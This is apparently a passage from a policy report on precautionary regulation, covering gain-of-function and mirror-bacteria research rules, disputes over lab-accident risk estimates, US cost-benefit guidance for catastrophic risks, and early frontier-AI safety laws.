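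The 2026 law has a better exit rule than the one it amends. It specifies what developers have to show and sets deadlines for authorities' decisions. Between three and seven years after the first decision under the law, the Commission must report on how the law is working. It must carry out a full evaluation two to three years after that report. Transgenic crops still have no comparable test. A company can win approval for an individual crop, but the law does not specify any evidence that would release the whole class.

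## Pathogen research and mirror bacteria

Genetic engineering in American laboratories also began under a precautionary default, but officials relaxed most of it within about ten years as evidence came in. Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous have been harder to regulate. Scientists' estimates of the chance of a disastrous accident differ by a factor of tens of millions, and the research might help prevent the kind of pandemic it could cause. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet, are in some ways an easier case because little depends on them.

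### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and notes that everyone observed it.

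Berg and two colleagues then organised a conference at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide whether to lift the moratorium. About 150 scientists came, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued such guidelines in June 1976. They required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them, and they prohibited the most worrying experiments. On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The council settled for a temporary halt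 to the riskier work.

NIH relaxed the rules as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear. In one direct test of these dangers, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. This infected the mice far less readily than the virus itself did. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed little or no special approval.

The 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, which slowed the first changes, but the whole episode probably set research back by no more than two or three years. It helped that scientists could do most experiments under containment, so they kept producing evidence about the risk as the guidelines were relaxed. It also helped that NIH could amend its own guidelines, whereas Europe needed new legislation to relax its rule for gene-edited crops.

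That approach suits dangers that show up in small experiments, but it would have been little use against a very rare disaster, because a decade of uneventful work could not rule one out. The guidelines have been heavily amended and are still in force. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk work (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

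### The American rules on enhanced pathogens

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people in flu studies. This is gain-of-function research, a term that also covers many harmless experiments.

In October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. About 18 NIH projects may have met that description. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and instead had a panel of officials review risky proposals case by case before NIH funded them. The panel reviewed only a few projects in its first five years.

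A broader policy followed in May 2024. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, gave it an A minus but regretted that officials would not publish details of the risky research (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without one.

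The United States Government (2026) finally issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment, if the outcome could seriously harm society. Scientists whose project might produce one of these outcomes must submit a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for avoiding them. An independent body then checks that the project falls outside the ban. Violators can lose federal research money for up to five years.

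The ban is a precautionary default with a weak exit rule. The White House must review it at least every four years, but the policy includes no evidence standard for ending it. The ban's scope also depends on officials' judgment, because a footnote requires them to weigh possible benefits for medicines and vaccines against the possible harm. Lipsitch thinks the result could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) objects that the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous while the penalties are high.

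The ban doesn't cover scientists who use only private money, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to include them. Purely computational work is also mostly exempt. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will instead monitor how AI is changing biology.

The 2025 suspension will continue until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The guidance was due in mid-November, but Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes*, which covers notices up to 16 November, still listed the research as paused. As with the European halt on modified crops, scientists cannot end the pause by supplying better evidence.

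### Two estimates forty million times apart

During the 2014 pause, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, tried to calculate the danger. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started with American records of accidents involving dangerous pathogens. Workers in high-containment laboratories had caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Models of how a transmissible flu virus would spread gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives

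0.2% × (5% to 60%) = roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year

Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. If a new virus spread as widely and killed 1% to 60% of those infected, it would kill 20 million to 1.6 billion people, according to the corrected figures in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015). The expected toll is between 2,000 and 1.6 million deaths per year of this work at one laboratory.

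Fouchier told a symposium that he preferred no numbers to ridiculous ones, but a month later he published his own estimate in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He used the same accident records and reduced the risk step by step to account for his laboratory's precautions and the properties of the virus. He concluded that an infection there would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years.

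Fouchier calculated the risk per worker. His laboratory had ten workers, and converting his figures to a laboratory of that size shows where the difference comes from. The objections in the table are from Lipsitch and Inglesby's (2015) *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

| Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
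| Only infections with viruses count, and there were none, so he uses fewer than one instead of four | 4 | A record of zero could still hide a rate of 3 in 2,044 |
| Ten people have access, compared with an average of 34 | 3.4 | Some people with access spend little time in the laboratory |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs prevent accidents | 10 | The figure is arbitrary |
| Workers are vaccinated | 2.9 | The accident record already includes many vaccinated workers |
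| Exposed workers take antiviral drugs | 5 | The record already includes treated workers too |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic, and only if someone notices the infection |
| Exposed workers go into quarantine | 100 | The figure is arbitrary, and someone must notice the exposure |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, so it spreads less well in people | 2 | Scientists justified the work as a guide to what could spread in people |
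| All of these together | about 40 million | |

The two factors of 100 matter most. Fouchier multiplies them to get 10,000, which assumes that treatment and quarantine fail independently. But both require someone to notice the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the two measures together reduce the risk by at most a factor of 10. That change alone lowers the estimate from 33 billion years to about 33 million.

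An accident can also bypass almost all the precautions at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby describe three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory, wrongly believing it was harmless or uncontaminated. The recipients would not have been using the original laboratory's safety cabinets and might not have had its vaccines.

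The higher estimate also has weaknesses. None of the four infections involved a virus, and Fouchier's laboratory had better protection than most of the laboratories in the records. The worst estimated death toll assumes that a virus could spread like pandemic flu and still kill as large a share of patients as bird flu has in known human cases. That share may be too high because mild cases often go unrecorded. Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledge that some allowance for extra precautions is reasonable, but they want impartial assessors to decide how much.

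An independent assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific came closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures than to Fouchier's. It put the chance that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Because that estimate covers the whole country, the implied risk per laboratory is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but it is still far higher than Fouchier's.

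### What a regulator can do with the range

Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem. A regulator who put 99% of their confidence in Fouchier's estimate and 1% in Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest one would still expect 20 deaths per laboratory-year, almost all of them because of the 1%. The highest figure largely determines the average, so anyone could sway the decision by producing a higher one. The regulator therefore has to examine the assumptions behind each estimate.

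The regulator does not need an exact answer. Suppose one laboratory's research would save 100 lives a year on average and an accidental pandemic would kill 20 million people. Expected deaths would equal lives saved if the chance of that pandemic were 5 in a million a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is 20 times that, and their highest is about 200 times. The regulator therefore has to decide whether a laboratory's precautions reduce the risk by a factor of between 20 and 200, which is far easier than deciding whether they reduce it by a factor of 40 million. A deadlier virus would require a larger reduction.

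Regular testing of laboratory workers could show how many infections go unnoticed, a number that is now assumed and on which much depends. The existing record is thin and probably incomplete. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens from 1975 to 2016, including a smallpox outbreak linked to a British laboratory and three SARS outbreaks in Asia.

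Lipsitch and Inglesby also suggest comparing the research with other uses of the same money. If safer flu research or faster vaccine production would save nearly as many lives, the dangerous experiments add little benefit to weigh against even a small risk. This comparison doesn't need a precise accident rate, which makes it one of the more practical suggestions in the dispute. But officials must predict what research will discover, and they often get that wrong.

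### Catastrophe on both sides

Natural flu pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years over the past century, and Fouchier argues that the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. He is very probably right, but whether to ban the experiments depends on how much they would reduce the danger from natural pandemics.

Fourteen laboratories were working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply that these laboratories would add between 0.14 and 1.4 percentage points to an annual natural pandemic risk of about 3.3%. A rough calculation suggests that, if natural and accidental pandemics were equally deadly, the research would have to prevent between 4% and 42% of natural pandemics, or an equivalent number of deaths, to be justified. On Gryphon's figures, the American research would have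 to prevent between 0.06% and 3%. A discovery that brought a vaccine forward by a few weeks might meet the lower targets, but the higher ones look out of reach.

Supporters hope the experiments will help health agencies recognise dangerous animal viruses before they spread among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that nobody has ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance, and that the 2009 pandemic virus lacked a mutation that experts had treated as a warning sign. They also see a tension in Fouchier's position, because the less the ferret viruses resemble ones that could spread in people, the safer they are but the less they reveal about the next pandemic. Fouchier thinks scientists can still use ferrets to learn the basics of how viruses travel through the air, which is a fair answer for basic science but a weaker one for surveillance.

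A broad ban could still do great harm if it stopped useful research. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that specialists fear the 2026 policy will leave America less prepared for outbreaks. The policy does not prohibit developing vaccines and other medical defences, and in an emergency the review body can consider a project within 30 days. Those provisions protect research with an obvious medical use better than research whose usefulness nobody has recognised yet. For this kind of work, a narrow ban on the most dangerous experiments is easier to defend than a broad, vaguely defined one.

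### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth consistently uses one form for its proteins and one for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists can make some mirror-image molecules, but nobody can make a mirror organism.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published an article in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, urging that nobody try to create mirror bacteria. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied it. The group included Inglesby, two Nobel laureates and the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up.

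The immune systems of people, animals and plants recognise and destroy microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The signatories' main worry was that mirror-image molecules might escape recognition, so a mirror bacterium could multiply in the body with little resistance. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either, so it could spread through the environment and be impossible to remove. The signatories thought that creating a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to create one, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

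One reply is that a mirror bacterium would probably starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it, and that it would lack the adaptations ordinary pathogens use to invade their hosts. The signatories answer that some nutrients have no handedness, and that a bacterium can kill simply by growing unchecked. There is no mirror organism to study, so both sides reason from the behaviour of molecules and ordinary bacteria. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore uncertain in the strict sense, and unlike in the flu dispute, there is no accident record to start from.

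Other scientists worry that restrictions could discourage medical research. The body breaks down mirror-image molecules slowly, which could make them useful as long-lasting drugs. The signatories want that research to continue, and chemists can make such drugs without living mirror cells. Deciding which steps towards a mirror cell to restrict is harder, because some of them would also help drug developers.

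Scientists discussed the subject again in 2025 at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar and at conferences in Paris and Manchester. The same year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms among the research that the federal government will not fund. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who campaigns against gain-of-function work, welcomed the footnote as in line with what many of the signatories wanted.

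### Stopping before anyone has invested

Banning mirror bacteria now would disrupt few people. The 2014 pause affected scientists who already had grants, staff and half-finished experiments, and who understandably fought to keep them. By contrast, no company sells a product made with mirror bacteria and hardly any careers depend on them, so the interested parties that delay precautions in Steel's account have not yet formed. Even if the ban turned out to be a mistake, little would be lost in the first ten years, because nobody could have made the organism in that time.

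Acting early means deciding with little knowledge, which is one side of a dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and by the time they know more, it is hard to change. A permanent ban on recombinant DNA in 1974 would also have seemed to sacrifice little, because nobody knew how useful the technology would be. By 1982, patients were using human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

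An early ban therefore needs a way to be lifted, which is harder to provide for mirror bacteria than it was after Asilomar. Scientists can safely test how immune systems react to mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce. A strong reaction would weaken the main argument for the ban, but it would not show how a whole organism would behave in the wild. The ban is meant to prevent the only direct test of that, so it could stay in place even if the organism were harmless.

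A ban on creating mirror bacteria would forgo any benefits they might bring. That would be a serious loss if they were likely to prevent a catastrophe, as some pathogen research might. So far nobody has made a strong case that they would, and the most promising medical uses of mirror molecules do not require mirror bacteria. If the forgone benefits were worth $10 billion and an escape would cost $10 trillion, the ban would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of an escape by more than one in 1,000.

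The ban's reach is limited because the American rule covers only federal money and UNESCO's committee can only advise. A single laboratory anywhere could create mirror bacteria, so acting early will help much less unless other governments and private funders adopt similar rules before the work becomes feasible.

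## American cost-benefit guidance: correcting the estimate instead of the rule

A government that worries about neglected catastrophes can keep judging case by case and make its officials count catastrophes properly, instead of adopting a precautionary default. In the United States, the obvious tool is Circular A-4, the manual that federal agencies follow when they estimate the costs and benefits of a regulation. The Biden administration revised it in 2023 in ways that gave catastrophes more weight, and the Trump administration withdrew the revision early in 2025.

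### Circular A-4 and the revision of 2023

American presidents since Ronald Reagan have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. The current order dates from 1993. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews the agencies' work, and in September 2003 it issued Circular A-4 to explain how to do the analysis. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) calls the 2003 text "the Economic Constitution of the United States". From 2009 to 2012, he ran the OMB office that conducts these reviews.

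According to the 2003 text, agencies that lack data can put off a decision while they gather more, bearing in mind that delay and research have costs too. If they cannot put a value on a benefit, they can calculate how large it would have to be to justify the regulation. The difficulty with delay, in Sunstein's view, is that an agency that knows too little to decide will probably know too little to calculate the cost of waiting. In Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), Farber calls the guidance on unquantifiable catastrophes vague and doubts that it was up to date even in 2003.

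In *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) asked OMB to cover catastrophic and existential risks, including distant ones, in the revision it was drafting. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), which summarizes the final text section by section, lists no such addition. But several general changes gave catastrophes more weight.

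One change in the revision let agencies in some cases include losses to people abroad in their main total. Under the 2003 text, agencies focus on American citizens and residents and report foreign effects separately (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so the main total under the 2003 text leaves out about 96% of the victims of a disaster that harms everyone equally.

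OMB also lowered the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future costs and benefits. The standard rates in 2003 were 3% and 7%, though agencies could try lower ones for effects on future generations. Preventing a $1 trillion loss 100 years from now is worth about $1.2 billion today at 7%, $52 billion at 3%, and $138 billion at the revision's 2%.

Finally, OMB stopped assuming that society is risk-neutral. A risk-neutral analyst treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion like a certain loss of $10 million. OMB now assumed that money matters more to people who have less of it, so that halving someone's income makes an extra dollar about 2.6 times as valuable to them. On this assumption, a society should be willing to give up 3.7% of its income to remove a 1% chance of losing 90% of it, although the expected loss is 0.9%.

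These changes increase the weight of a catastrophe only after an analyst has given it a probability.

### The case for putting numbers on catastrophe

A year earlier, Phillips-Robins (2022) had proposed a more direct amendment in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. Phillips-Robins shares the view that agencies neglect catastrophe, and reports that no public regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of limiting pandemics, regulating hostile AI or preventing bioterrorism. One reason for the neglect, besides psychology and short-sighted politics, is that everyone benefits from preventing a catastrophe whether or not they help to pay for it.

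Phillips-Robins nevertheless rejects the precautionary principle. Under the proposed amendment, agencies would quantify catastrophic risks as far as they could and explain in words why a policy made sense. The effect could be large. Suppose a pandemic would kill 10 million Americans, and an agency values each death averted at $10 million, roughly what American agencies have typically used. A regulation that cut the yearly chance of that pandemic by one in 100,000 would be worth $1 billion a year.

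But Circular A-4 covers only formal regulations. It did not apply to the exemption of the Macondo well, and it does not govern which pathogen experiments the government funds. The paper therefore also proposes an executive order requiring agencies to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their fields, with experts' estimates of their probabilities.

The main argument against precaution is that officials cannot avoid assuming probabilities, even when they decide to do nothing. An agency that refuses to spend $100 million on preventing a $10 billion disaster is acting as if the measure would reduce the chance of disaster by less than one percentage point, whether or not anyone has written the figure down. Phillips-Robins concludes that officials should state the probabilities they are assuming and try to improve them.

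Philosophers have a related argument that people who bet without consistent probabilities can be sold a set of bets, called a "Dutch book", that loses them money whatever happens. Suppose an official would pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if a disaster happens, and $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it does not. Whoever sells both tickets collects $110 and pays out $100. Consistent probabilities would protect the official from this loss, but they could still be badly wrong, since a 1% chance of disaster and a 99% chance of no disaster are as consistent as 50% and 50%.

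Sunstein agrees that choices reveal subjective probabilities but does not think this makes the probabilities worth acting on. His two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers also imply probabilities. Someone who has to draw a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of blue and green balls will draw one, but the choice doesn't reveal the mix.

As Phillips-Robins argues, an official who ignores a possible catastrophe is still making a bet about it, but that does not settle who should make that judgment. If officials habitually assume low probabilities for unfamiliar disasters, requiring them to write those probabilities down will expose the habit but may not change it.

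Defenders of precaution often limit it to threats that are plausible enough. The paper argues that nobody can set that threshold without numbers. A 0.01% chance of a nuclear accident might be acceptable, while a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory might not, and officials who know enough to make that distinction may as well do a cost-benefit analysis. This objection is strong against a vague principle that officials apply case by case, but weaker against a default with a simple trigger, such as the one that covers every new medicine, because officials can apply it without estimating anything. Legislators need only one rough estimate of the odds for the whole class when they choose the rule.

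The paper also objects that precaution does little to help officials choose between measures. No policy can rule out a pandemic, so an official told to avoid the worst outcome still doesn't know how to divide a budget between vaccines and surveillance. A default can set a specific restriction, but only on an activity that someone can restrict. For natural pandemics, officials have to decide how much to spend and on what, and better estimates would help them more than a default would.

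### Break-even analysis and where it fails

When regulators know the range of a benefit but not the probabilities within it, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis. In one of his examples, a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so the regulation should go ahead. In another, a new technology has costs of $500 million and benefits between $600 million and $500 billion, so a ban would be a mistake.

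The method can still help if the range includes some bad results. Suppose the cybersecurity regulation would bring either $20 million or $5 billion in benefits. It is worthwhile if the chance of the higher figure is above about 1.6%, so regulators only have to decide whether the chance exceeds that threshold.

Sometimes regulators cannot tell whether the probability of harm is above or below the break-even point. Sunstein imagines a technology that would bring $900 million in benefits but might also do exceptionally serious harm, with a probability nobody can estimate. If the harm would be $900 billion, the break-even probability is one in 1,000, but a regulator may have no idea whether the true probability is one in 10 or one in 10 million. In a harder case, the benefits and the harms could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more.

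An old suggestion is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but the probabilities then depend on how one lists them. The chance of catastrophe is one-half if the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but one-third if it is "catastrophe", "minor harm" and "no harm". Sunstein rejects the suggestion as arbitrary.

He thinks complete uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that officials can often say, for example, that a probability is between 1% and 5%. If spending $50 million would prevent a $10 billion disaster, any probability in that range justifies the expense. But he thinks some exceptions already exist, and he discusses artificial intelligence as a possible one.

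### Maximin and lost "miracles"

For such cases some philosophers recommend maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner illustrates its appeal with two gambles. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, option B looks sensible, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of death.

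Gardiner took three of his four conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls and added the fourth, that the threat must be realistic. Mirror bacteria come close to meeting all four, since a ban would give up few known benefits. Gardiner's own examples were climate change and genetically modified crops. Sunstein thinks the crops example has become less convincing over time. He also doubts that climate change meets the condition that people care little about the gains they give up, because following maximin would make energy much more expensive and probably increase poverty and unemployment.

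That condition limits how useful maximin can be, because expensive precautions don't meet it and hardly anyone needs a theory to recommend a precaution that costs almost nothing.

Economists commonly object that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. Maximin would require the regulator to reject the drug. Sunstein answers that the objection fails under true uncertainty, where nobody can supply a figure like 0.001%.

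He proposes comparing the sizes of the outcomes even when the probabilities are unknown. Suppose a new technology would bring in $2 billion a year at best and cost $10 million a year at worst. Maximin favours a ban, but few people would give up a chance of $2 billion a year to avoid such a small loss. A ban would make sense if the worst case were the collapse of civilisation and the best case were a slightly cheaper product.

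The number of hazards matters too. A society that faced 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend everything on eliminating the first few and have nothing left for ordinary hazards, including some with a 90% chance of doing serious harm.

Sunstein also wants regulators to consider the best cases, which may include "miracles". He argues that eliminating the worst cases of artificial intelligence would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. But he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a real catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If the measures turn out to be excessive, he writes, "well, so be it". Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, thus comes close to accepting a precautionary default for a small class of catastrophes.

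### Losses without a limit

Cost-benefit analysis can fail even when analysts have probabilities, if the worst outcomes are bad enough. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this for climate change. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a 90% chance of warming the world by between 2 and 5°C, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than 5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is below one in a trillion if the probabilities follow a bell curve, but it could be above one in 100 if they have a fat tail. Scientists do not have enough data on extreme warming to tell which distribution is right.

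Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines a fat tail with the usual assumption that losses hurt more as people get poorer. Suppose a disaster that causes 10 units of suffering has a one-in-10 chance of happening, one that causes 100 has a one-in-100 chance, and so on without end. Each disaster adds one unit to the expected total, so the total has no limit. Society should then apparently give up almost everything to reduce the danger.

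The 2023 revision's assumption about income leads in the same direction. The table applies it to a 1% chance of losing most of society's income.

| Share of income lost | Expected loss | Share of income worth paying to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 12% |
| 99.99% | 1.0% | 56% |

If the loss were total, the answer would be 100%, however small the probability.

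The usual reply is that real losses are bounded. Human extinction sets the limit, and people do not treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad, since they accept some risk of dying for the sake of other things. Phillips-Robins accepts this reply but points out that the result then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit. In the table, lowering the maximum loss from 99.99% to 99% reduces the payment from 56% of income to 12%, and the choice between the two limits is largely arbitrary.

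### The particle accelerator

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. He discussed particle accelerators, which some scientists thought had a tiny chance of producing a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that could compress the Earth into an extremely dense sphere. If an accelerator's research is worth $1 billion, Posner's figure implies the research is justified only if the chance of this disaster is below one in 600,000.

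But $600 trillion is only about $75,000 for each of the 8 billion people alive. If each life were valued at $10 million, the loss would be $80 quadrillion and the acceptable chance would be one in 80 million. An analyst who also counts future generations can make the acceptable chance almost as small as they like, and regulators would then have to ban any experiment that somebody suggested might end the world.

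Ignoring tiny probabilities altogether is hard to justify. Suppose a policy is certain to save one life, and we repeatedly cut its chance of success by 1% while multiplying the number of lives it would save by ten. Each step looks like an improvement, but after 1,000 steps the chance of saving anybody is about one in 23,000. Anyone who rejects the final policy has to explain which step was a mistake.

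A better answer is to doubt enormous claims more. A claim that a policy will save billions of lives is more likely to contain an error than a claim that it will save ten. If officials give a claim of 100 lives saved a 10% chance of being right, and a claim of 100 million a one-in-a-billion chance, the expected benefit is 10 lives for the smaller claim and 0.1 for the larger. But officials could use the same reasoning to dismiss a real threat because it was huge and unprecedented.

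Phillips-Robins would therefore require a convincing verbal argument alongside any calculation that relies on tiny probabilities. In the case of particle accelerators, the verbal argument was more useful than the calculations. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon at higher energies than accelerators produce for billions of years without destroying it.

### Writing caution into the formula

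Farber avoids infinite totals by cutting off the tail at a plausible worst case, then giving that case a heavy weight to make up for what he has left out. In his α-precautionary principle, α is the weight on the worst case. For climate change, he supposes that the worst case would cost $1,000 trillion and that the best case would bring a gain of $1 trillion. Even if α is only 0.01, which is very optimistic, the weighted loss is

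0.01 × $1,000 trillion − 0.99 × $1 trillion = about $9 trillion

so large investments in prevention are still worthwhile. His worst case comes from an estimate of the value of world consumption that is actually $10,000 trillion, and using that figure would raise the result to about $99 trillion. The choice of worst case therefore matters as much here as the choice of limit does in Weitzman's problem.

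Farber suggests that OMB could publish a standard α and review any agency that departed from it. This would build a fixed degree of caution into the analysis, as the disproportion factor does for British oil platforms. It would be close to a precautionary default, but would also count the best case. Correcting the estimate is therefore less different from adopting a rule than it first appears, because both require someone to decide in advance how cautious to be.

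### Guidance that a president can withdraw

The revised Circular A-4 applied to proposed regulations from March 2024 and to most final ones from January 2025. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 31 January 2025, directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text. *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley, 2025) reports that OMB did so in February. The revision had covered most final regulations for only about a month, too short to show whether it would have reduced regulators' neglect of catastrophic risks.

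The same order requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and limits the total cost of new regulations regardless of their benefits. A regulation that cost $100 million and averted an expected loss of $10 billion would use as much of an agency's allowance as a useless one with the same cost. The order exempts national security regulations, so some measures against catastrophe may be exempt.

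The 1993 order still requires agencies to do cost-benefit analysis, but Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that the new policies have substantially changed its effect. An October 2025 OMB memo cut the time for reviewing deregulatory measures from 90 days to 28, according to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025). The memo also lets agencies leave some benefits of deregulation unquantified, such as a wider "scope of private freedom".

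In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of its air pollution rules, though it still estimates how far emissions will fall. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports the agency's explanation that the old figures implied too much certainty. But uncertainty is a reason to publish a range of values, and a benefit with no value attached is easier to overlook. Under these policies, a hard-to-measure benefit can count in favour of deregulation, while an uncertain health benefit is left out of the money total. An agency could leave out the harm from an uncertain catastrophe in the same way.

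Phillips-Robins rejected the precautionary principle partly because cost-benefit analysis was too entrenched to replace. That argument looks much weaker now. Stuart Shapiro, a former OMB analyst who wrote the essay in The Regulatory Review, recalls that a president's preferences almost always prevailed when the analysis conflicted with them. He thinks cost-benefit analysis can now survive only outside the executive branch.

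Laws are harder to withdraw than guidance. As Mondaq notes, Congress directed the Environmental Protection Agency to set air standards without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health, so the standards do not lapse when the agency stops calculating that value. A default set in law would be similarly protected, although officials could still apply it weakly, as they sometimes have with the children's safety factor for pesticides. It could also outlast the evidence for it, as Europe's rule on genetically modified crops did.

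Better analysis can do much to reduce the neglect of catastrophic risks when officials can at least put bounds on their probability. When officials cannot, analysis makes them state their assumptions but gives them little help in choosing those assumptions. Congress could make the analysis more durable by writing the proposed annual risk reports into law. Agencies would then have to keep publishing experts' estimates even under a president who did not want them, and outsiders could check whether the agencies had acted on those estimates.

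## Frontier AI law: who has to prove what

Most laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, let a company release a model without showing that it is safe. The company has to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, but a government that wants to stop the release usually has to supply evidence that the model is dangerous. In the spring of 2026 the White House considered reversing that burden of proof, then settled for voluntary tests.

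### From S.B. 1047 to published safety plans

California nearly adopted a stricter rule in 2024. The bill, S.B. 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required them to be able to shut the model down completely. But developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the state would have had to challenge them in court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September after strong opposition from the industry.

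S.B. 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is much milder, and so is New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that all nine share a core: developers assess a model's risks, take steps to reduce them, and publish their safety plan, sometimes with parts removed. New York also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A company with thin evidence of safety may still release its model.

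Legislators in both states considered making developers hire outside evaluators but settled for making them disclose whether they used one. Illinois requires outside evaluation under S.B. 315, approved in 2026. An outside evaluator may find dangers that a company missed or preferred not to look for, but CSIS still considers the Illinois measure light-touch. It also observes that the strictest state proposals failed, while those resembling what companies already did became law.

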